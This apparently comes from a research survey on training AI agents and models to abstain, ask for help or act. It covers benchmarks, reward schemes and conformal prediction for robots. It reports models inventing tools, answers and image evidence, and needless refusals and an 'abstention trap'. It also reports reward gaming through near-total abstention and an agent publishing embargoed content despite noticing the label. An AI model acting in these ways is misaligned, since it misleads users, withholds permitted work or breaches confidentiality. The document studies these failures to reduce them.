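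*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) isolates the choice an agent faces before it uses a tool. For each question in the benchmark, the model chooses among four responses: call a tool, ask for more information, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up.

When2Call starts with questions that a given tool can answer. For each one, a language model wrote a related question that the tool could not answer, and also rewrote the original to leave out a detail that the tool requires. The mismatches can be subtle, as when a tool that looks up student records may not return the grades a user asks for. This makes When2Call harder than tests that pair a question with an obviously irrelevant tool.

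*RealControlBench* (2026) adds a second step to this kind of test. After the agent calls a tool, asks or abstains, the benchmark supplies whatever was missing, and the agent should then make the call. This step exposes an agent that has learned to refuse a topic instead of noticing that a tool is absent.

### Examples with something removed

The simplest training method is supervised learning from examples in which a condition fails and the recorded response is to abstain. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training doesn't teach models to abstain. Models that answer questions about images will often describe an image they never received. Their training data always include the right image, so their training loss never depends on how they respond to a blank one.

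Ordinary training may hardly reward looking at the image at all. Compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image. The difference in their average loss is

I(answer; image | question),

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the wording of a question nearly gives away the answer, this is close to zero. On the questions in the study, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image 46% of the time.

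Their remedy has two stages. The first trains the part of the network that connects images to language, by contrasting the right image for a question with wrong ones. The second uses 12,000 examples, made by pairing each of 3,000 questions with four images: its own, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and an unrelated one. The model is trained to answer normally when the image is the right one and to state the problem in the other three cases.

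Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to ten models, some of them several times with different random seeds. The share of invalid images for which a model invented evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, a benchmark absent from the training data, the rate fell from 38% to 5%, and accuracy on valid images changed by at most one point. Most remaining errors involved a wrong image of the same kind as the correct one, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

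The training also made the model refuse some valid images, at an unpredictable rate. Four copies of one model, trained with different seeds, refused between 3.5% and 25% of them. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, so developers should measure needless refusals in the exact copy they plan to deploy. The benefit required training examples in which the image itself was missing or wrong, and adding general examples of refusal did not produce it.

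### Preference training

Supervised training shows the model only the right response to a request. Preference training also shows it a wrong response and raises the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one. For example, when no available tool suits the request, the preferred response might be "I can't look that up" and the rejected one a call to an invented tool.

Ross and colleagues compared the two methods on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Half of the preference data paired a correct tool call with a faulty one, to keep the models from becoming too cautious. All figures are percentages. The last two columns come from a separate benchmark, BFCL.

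| Model and training | Right choice on When2Call | Invents a tool when given none | Correct tool calls | Rejects irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 47.8 | 16 | 57.9 | 41.1 |
| 4B, supervised examples | 67.8 | 4.3 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| 4B, preferences | 69.1 | 1.9 | 54.0 | 77.4 |
| 8B, ordinary | 49.1 | 19 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| 8B, supervised examples | 68.2 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| 8B, preferences | 70.0 | 1.2 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

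Supervised examples lowered the smaller model's tool-calling accuracy by about six points, and preference training lowered it by about four. Preference training did not lower the larger model's accuracy. The gain on BFCL shows that the behaviour transferred to new questions and tools, but the failed condition was still a missing tool, so it doesn't show that the models would stop for a different problem, such as two conflicting records.

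### Rewards for right, wrong and abstained outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. If developers set separate rewards for right, wrong and abstained outcomes, a model that maximises its average reward should act when

p > (R_abstained − R_wrong) / (R_right − R_wrong).

Rewards of 1, −20 and −0.5 for right, wrong and abstained outcomes reproduce the threshold of 0.93. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, the threshold is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. In *TruthRL* (2025), training with a reward of this kind quickly reduced abstention to almost zero, while rewards of 1, −1 and 0 preserved it.

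The second scheme sets the threshold at 0.5 for every question, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. *TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining from 1, when all of the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a search agent a reward of 1 − p for abstaining, where p is the agent's estimated chance of success before this training. It then subtracts a penalty that corrects for too much or too little refusal. Leaving that penalty aside, both schemes still give answering and abstaining the same expected reward when the chance of success is 0.5. They strengthen the training signal on very easy and very hard questions, but neither suits an action whose failure would do twenty times as much harm as its success would do good.

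Simply raising the penalty for mistakes can ruin training. A common method, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model starts with a 10% success rate, about 66% of groups of four attempts contain no correct answer, and in those groups any abstention scores higher than the wrong answers. The model learns to abstain more, until every response in a group is an abstention. All the rewards are then equal, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and found that it can happen before the model has explored enough to find correct answers.

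One way to avoid the trap is to train the model to answer and state its confidence, and apply the threshold afterwards. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) favours this kind of reward, as long as it weights correctness more heavily than accurate confidence. A deployer could then change the threshold without retraining.

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence can also make it abstain too often. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The model abstained on about 99% of them under two reward schemes and on 0.6% under a third, compared with 3% before training. The 99% rate is possibly because a model that gives a non-answer and reports zero confidence in it is perfectly calibrated.

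### What reinforcement learning does to agents

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the When2Call choices. They found that rewarding the right choice also made the model more confident in its wrong ones. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to its own text. The perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5% before training and 70.2% afterwards, so low perplexity became a much weaker sign that a decision was right.

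The TRUST method multiplies the reward for a right choice by a factor that grows as the model gives the right decision a higher probability relative to a wrong one. This brought the overlap back to 35.3%. All figures in the table are percentages or scores out of 100, and the last two columns come from benchmarks not used in training.

| Training | Right choice | Invented tools | Invented answers | BFCL conversations | ToolSandbox |
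|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 39.4 |
| TRUST | 80.8 | 17.8 | 5.1 | 49.6 | 56.4 |

Plain reinforcement learning made the model invent fewer tools, but it also made the model invent more answers and cut its score on long conversations by more than half. On ToolSandbox, the model's score for noticing insufficient information rose from 90.8 to 96.0, but its score on tasks with several tool calls fell from 38.1 to 21.2. TRUST avoided most of this damage, though it left more invented tools than plain reinforcement learning did.

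Reinforcement learning can also improve the questions agents ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 software and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a person. The agents couldn't find or guess the missing facts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three tries when it had all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask.

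The training reward combines the share of questions that were relevant with the share of gaps that they resolved. This discourages asking about everything: an agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Trinh and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way asked better questions and solved more tasks, and that the gains transferred between software and database work. The transfer is better evidence of a general skill than a gain on new questions of the same kind, although both domains involved missing, ambiguous or contradictory instructions.

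### Prompting, and acting on a recognised problem

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes far fewer resources than training. AgentAbstain gave three models an instruction to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. The instruction was written with the benchmark's categories in mind, so it may help less on other tasks.

| Model | Instruction | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both | Needless refusals |
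|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 92% | 44% | 40% | 5% |
| | Added | 85% | 75% | 63% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 87% | 43% | 37% | 8% |
| | Added | 88% | 67% | 58% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76% | 79% | 59% | 19% |
| | Added | 56% | 93% | 51% | 41% |

The study separates willingness to act from the ability to distinguish the two kinds of task. It measures that ability by

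d′ = z(share of unsound tasks refused) − z(share of sound tasks refused),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The instruction raised d′ from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash, but hardly changed it for Opus (1.73 to 1.77). Opus mostly became more reluctant to act.

Whether that reluctance is worthwhile depends on how common unsound requests are. If we use the penalties from the start of this section and count every failure to abstain as a wrong action, giving Opus the instruction is worthwhile only when more than about 11% of requests are unsound. For Gemini 3 Flash, the threshold is about 1.5%.

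An agent can also notice a problem and carry on. GPT-5.4 read out a label that said "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content. In the three AgentAbstain categories where the problem appears only in a tool's output, 74% of failures came after the agent received that output. But an agent can receive a fact without understanding what it implies, so this evidence does not establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that these failures are mostly a matter of compliance, not awareness. In one task, location records placed a pedestrian at two points 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models examined questioned this.

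The right fix depends on which failure occurred. A model that overlooks the 7 km needs training on contradictory records or a program that calculates speeds. If a model reads the label and publishes anyway, its training should reward what it does rather than how it describes the problem. A check outside the model can also block publication.

### Robots that ask for help

A VLA that outputs only movements has no way to decline an instruction. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a LIBERO instruction with meaningless characters such as "xxx", the policy still reached for the salad dressing. A robot that stands still has not necessarily refused, so *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) pairs each impossible instruction with a possible one from the same starting state. It treats the robot's behavior as evidence of refusal only if the robot can do the possible task and suppresses the movements that belong to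 the impossible one.

Robots that use a language model to plan can ask in words. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that decides when such a planner should ask. It leaves the model's weights alone and sets a threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns confidence scores into sets of plausible answers:

1. Developers collect N example situations in which they know the right next action. The language model proposes several options for each and gives every option a confidence between 0 and 1.
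2. For each situation, they record 1 minus the confidence in the right option, and sort these values from smallest to largest.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and take the value at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 examples and ε = 0.1, q is the 90th value. If q is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. If a user asks it to fetch "the bottle" when there are two, it might give them confidences of 0.5 and 0.4, keep both and ask which one the user means. With confidences of 0.85 and 0.1, it would keep only the first and fetch it.

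The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the examples. Its value is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions among theirs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th value, in which case the right option stays in the set. The guarantee holds even if the language model's confidences are inaccurate, but inaccurate confidences produce larger sets and more questions.

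The 90% is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks. If the robot acts alone half the time and all the errors fall in that half, 20% of its unassisted actions could be wrong, far above the roughly 7% that the 0.93 threshold allows. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. A new kitchen or a new group of users can break the assumption about the source, so the register should list that assumption with those events as its voiding conditions.

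Later work has extended the approach, for example to teams of robots in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024). Newer benchmarks test a wider range of reasons to stop. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) has eight categories of reasons, including missing objects, actions the robot can't perform, and tasks that are already done.

### Conditions the system cannot perceive

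No training can make an agent act in one situation and stop in another if the two look identical to it, as the bound for indistinguishable worlds shows. All these methods therefore fail when the condition that should make the agent abstain changes nothing it perceives.

Many other failures are easier to fix because the evidence is available, but the system ignores it or doesn't look for it. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it saw just the task description. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a robot must find objects that may not be in the location given in the instruction, so it has to search before it can report one missing. Simply adding a "not found" action can make a robot give up too early, so training for such tasks has to reward searching as well as stopping.

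An agent also has to know where to get missing information. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) gives this rule: look up or verify facts, such as an order number, and ask the user about preferences, such as a colour. A user can't be expected to know whether a payment has gone through, but the agent has to ask which of two suitable gifts they would prefer because no database records it.

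When neither looking nor asking can reveal the condition, a system can still learn how often acting goes wrong. The arm in the earlier example can't see whether a bottle is wet. If one bottle in ten is wet, it succeeds about 89% of the time. That is below the 93% threshold for acting without asking in that example, so the arm should ask before every lift. Training on outcomes can teach it to do this, provided that wet bottles are as common in training as in the factory.
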